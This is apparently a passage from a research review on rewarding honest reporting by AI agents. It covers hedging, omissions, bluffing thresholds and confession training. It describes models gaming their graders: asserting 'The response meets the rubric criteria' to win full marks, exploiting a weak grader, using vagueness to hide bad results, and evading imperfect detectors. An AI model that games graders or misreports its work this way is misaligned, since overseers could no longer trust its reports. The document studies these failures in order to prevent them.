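The list mixes hedges with approximators. It contains "roughly" and "about", but not "should" or "believe". At 19 words, the example report is too short to get a free hedge, so it would lose about 10% of its reward for "roughly 90%" but nothing for the login and migration statements.

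An agent can also avoid a penalty on hedges by leaving facts out. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares training on its claim-by-claim reward with training on a single score from 0 to 10. The judge's instructions for the single score included penalising strategic hedging and treating false claims as worse than omissions. Models trained on that score soon wrote much shorter captions, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. For one of them, whose judge saw no reference caption, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 out of 100. A model trained on the claim-by-claim reward reached 49.8.

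Even the claim-by-claim reward has this trade-off. Its judge grades errors from 1 to 3, with false claims usually at 3, omissions at 2 and matters of style at 1. The researchers varied how much more the serious errors cost:

| Cost of errors at levels 1, 2 and 3 | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

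Each increase removed some false claims and added some omissions. A developer who raises the penalty for overclaims in agent reports should expect the same, and needs to count omissions as well as false claims.

### Paying for an answer that nobody can check

The reward for an honest "untested" is hard to set because an agent can always give that answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the general problem of rewarding one answer without checking it. In one of its tasks, a model decides whether a short program is correct. The model earns b for answering "correct", without any check. It can also answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program should fail, and it earns r if the program does fail on that input.

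On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model's failing inputs work with probability p, looking for one earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr/b > 1.

One of the code models found a working input 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, though some just above it shifted towards bluffing before recovering.

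Runs slightly below the threshold could also stay honest, because training made the model better at the honest task. The researchers showed this by comparing real checking with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, at the model's initial success rate. At pr/b = 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, four models whose answers were checked by a program ended up honest on 68–85% of the relevant puzzles, while all four models trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the reward from real checking rose as the model improved. A matcher with nearly random verdicts would resemble the lottery.

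An agent that can write "untested" faces a choice similar to the one in the mathematics setting, where "I don't know" earned b and a correct answer earned r. Suppose a confirmed test result earns 1, a failed attempt earns nothing, and 0.1 is deducted for every attempt. If the test environment works only 70% of the time, an attempt earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average. "Untested" then has to earn less than 0.6, or the agent will stop trying. It would be fairer to also give credit for a documented attempt that failed, since a grader can check that against the log too.

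Raising r much further causes a different problem, false alarms about correct work. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, whereas at pr/b = 2 they had done about as well as before training. The false alarms brought no reward, since no input can expose a fault in a correct program. Training on buggy programs had made the models more likely to answer "buggy" for any program. An agent that gets a large bonus for admitting problems could likewise start to report doubts about work that is fine, even if the matcher never rewards those reports.

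Bottman and Oblomkov also explain why a habit is hard to reverse once an agent has it. With GRPO, the expected push towards one of two answers is proportional to

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × the difference in expected reward,

where n is the number of attempts at each task and h is how often the model gives that answer. With eight attempts, the first two factors give 1.75 when h is 0.5 and only 0.14 when h is 0.98. If an agent writes "should" in 98% of its reports, GRPO rarely has a flat version to compare with the hedged one. A developer who corrects the rule at that stage will see little change.

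Their remedy is to reward honest attempts generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where models trained from the start fell to 4–15%. These were small models that chose between two answers, so the exact thresholds may not hold for an agent that can phrase a report freely.

### Graders that credit confidence

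All the incentives so far depend on someone comparing the report with the record. Some graders see only the text and can push an agent towards overclaiming. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a language-model judge that scored each answer against a list of criteria. One group of models had first learned to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the criteria.

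As training continued, those models increasingly claimed to have met the criteria instead of meeting them. One task was to derive a physics formula. One of the models described a derivation, said it was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. A different model wrote out the formula and explained its restriction, but got 0.648 on the same task.

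After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first group's answers for claims of this kind. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, this time with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, and the group's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Models that were first trained with word-by-word guidance from the larger model on their own answers hardly developed the habit. The search flagged 1.7% of their answers, and regrading lowered their score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

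A sentence such as "I implemented and verified all requirements" could affect a grader of agent reports in the same way. For its final results, *OPD Before RL* used another judge, which had to quote the passage that met each criterion, and checked that the quotation was in the answer. A matcher can similarly quote the line of the work log that supports each claim.

Yang and colleagues mention a related study in which language-model judges relied on confident closing language, and another in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's actions learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. But when researchers submitted the same persuasive text, with no information about the task, in reply to every question, GPT-4 as the judge preferred it less than 1% of the time.

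People may have introduced some of this bias. Developers train reward models, which predict which answer people will prefer, on human comparisons of answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the people who made such comparisons were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A reward model trained on these comparisons will tend to give hedged answers lower scores, whether or not the doubt is justified.

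A grader that rewards confident wording encourages flat claims, just as one that rewards good news encourages an agent to round coverage upwards. If the grader adds 0.6 to the reward for every flat claim, the expected reward for a flat claim under the skipping rule rises to 4p − 2.4, and the break-even point falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The agent would then flatly state some claims that have a 65% chance of being correct, which it would otherwise have hedged. A developer who combines a matcher with a general quality score therefore has to test the two together, because the quality score can cancel the matcher's penalty.

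### Scoring an admission apart from the answer

An agent that admits a failure in its report may lose reward for the task itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments that removed this conflict by having the model produce two outputs. The model first answers the user, and the usual graders score that answer. It then receives a system message requesting a confession, which must list the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

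The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases. The confession rate this implies depends on how often the model broke an instruction. It would have confessed in about 91% of the cases where it broke one if those made up half of all cases, but in only about 56% if they made up a tenth.

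In one experiment, a weak grader scored both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which appeared more accurate but became less so. Its confessions meanwhile became more accurate, because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining failures to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

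In a confession, an agent could disclose that it never ran the login code or counted the tables. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, so the agent might still write "the migration completed" in its report. The developer would have to read both documents, or a program would have to copy the admissions into the report. The agent also earns full marks on its confession for admitting that it didn't run a check, so any incentive to run the check has to come from the other reward. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data.

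### How people use vagueness

People also trade precision against the risk of being wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) found that people judging estimates given as ranges often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a much wider one that contained it. An agent trained on such preferences would give ranges that are too narrow. The interval score penalizes both width and misses, and at least lets the developer decide how much weight to give precision.

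Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, let people choose between a precise and a coarse answer to the same question. People tended to give the precise answer if they were confident enough in it, and the coarse one otherwise. This is a sensible policy for someone who relies on memory, but an agent has a log, so it can usually look up the exact answer instead of giving a coarse one.

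People can also use vagueness to hide bad news. *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) describes a game in which two players decided whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the player who moved first, the leader, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, the pair did best if both contributed, but a second player who knew the value would have done better by not contributing. When leaders had to send a precise message, they often exaggerated the value. When they could be vague, they used vague messages for the intermediate value but not for the high one. The second players did not seem to realise what the vagueness meant.

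A heavy penalty for false flat claims could produce the same pattern in agent reports. An agent might write "all 412 tests pass" when they do, and "most tests pass" when 29 fail. Both statements are true, and a developer who reads one report at a time may not notice that only the good result came with a number. The matcher has the exact counts, so it can check whether the agent gives numbers about as often for bad results as for good ones, as an agent with nothing to hide should.

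### Three reports of the same work

A developer can look for some of these faults before any training by using the three-report test that Yang and colleagues propose. For the running example, the reports could be:

- **Overstated:** "All tests pass, coverage is 95%, the login fix works, and the migration completed."
- **Faithful:** "371 of 412 tests pass and coverage is 87.4%. I have not run the login code since I edited it. The migration command exited with code 0, but I have not counted the tables."
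- **Over-hedged:** "Some tests may pass, coverage may be above 80%, the login fix may work, and the migration may have completed."

The agents' reporting scores depend on the scoring rule. The Brier penalty in this table is calculated with "may" as a probability of 0.5. The last row uses the verdict table for hedged and flat claims and does not count the exit code as a check of the tables.

| Reporting score | Overstated | Faithful | Over-hedged |
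|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false flat claims | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of core claims that are true | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of statements that fit what the agent checked | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Counting false claims gives the faithful and the over-hedged report the same score, so an agent trained on that count could drop every figure from its reports without lowering its score. The share of true core claims separates the two reports only because three tables were missing. If the migration had worked, the over-hedged report would also have scored 1. The Brier penalty and the comparison with the agent's checks would still have separated them.

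The faithful version should keep whatever the agent achieved. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only the supporting import. A good correction keeps the other six places and says that the button is unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know which parts were done. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that training feedback should identify the claim, the discrepancy and the record that settles it.

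Nobody has run this test or trained an agent on such feedback. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Three prepared reports can't reveal this evasion, because the agent may find wording the developer didn't think to include. The developer would have to repeat the test during training, with overstated and over-hedged versions built from phrases the agent has started to use.
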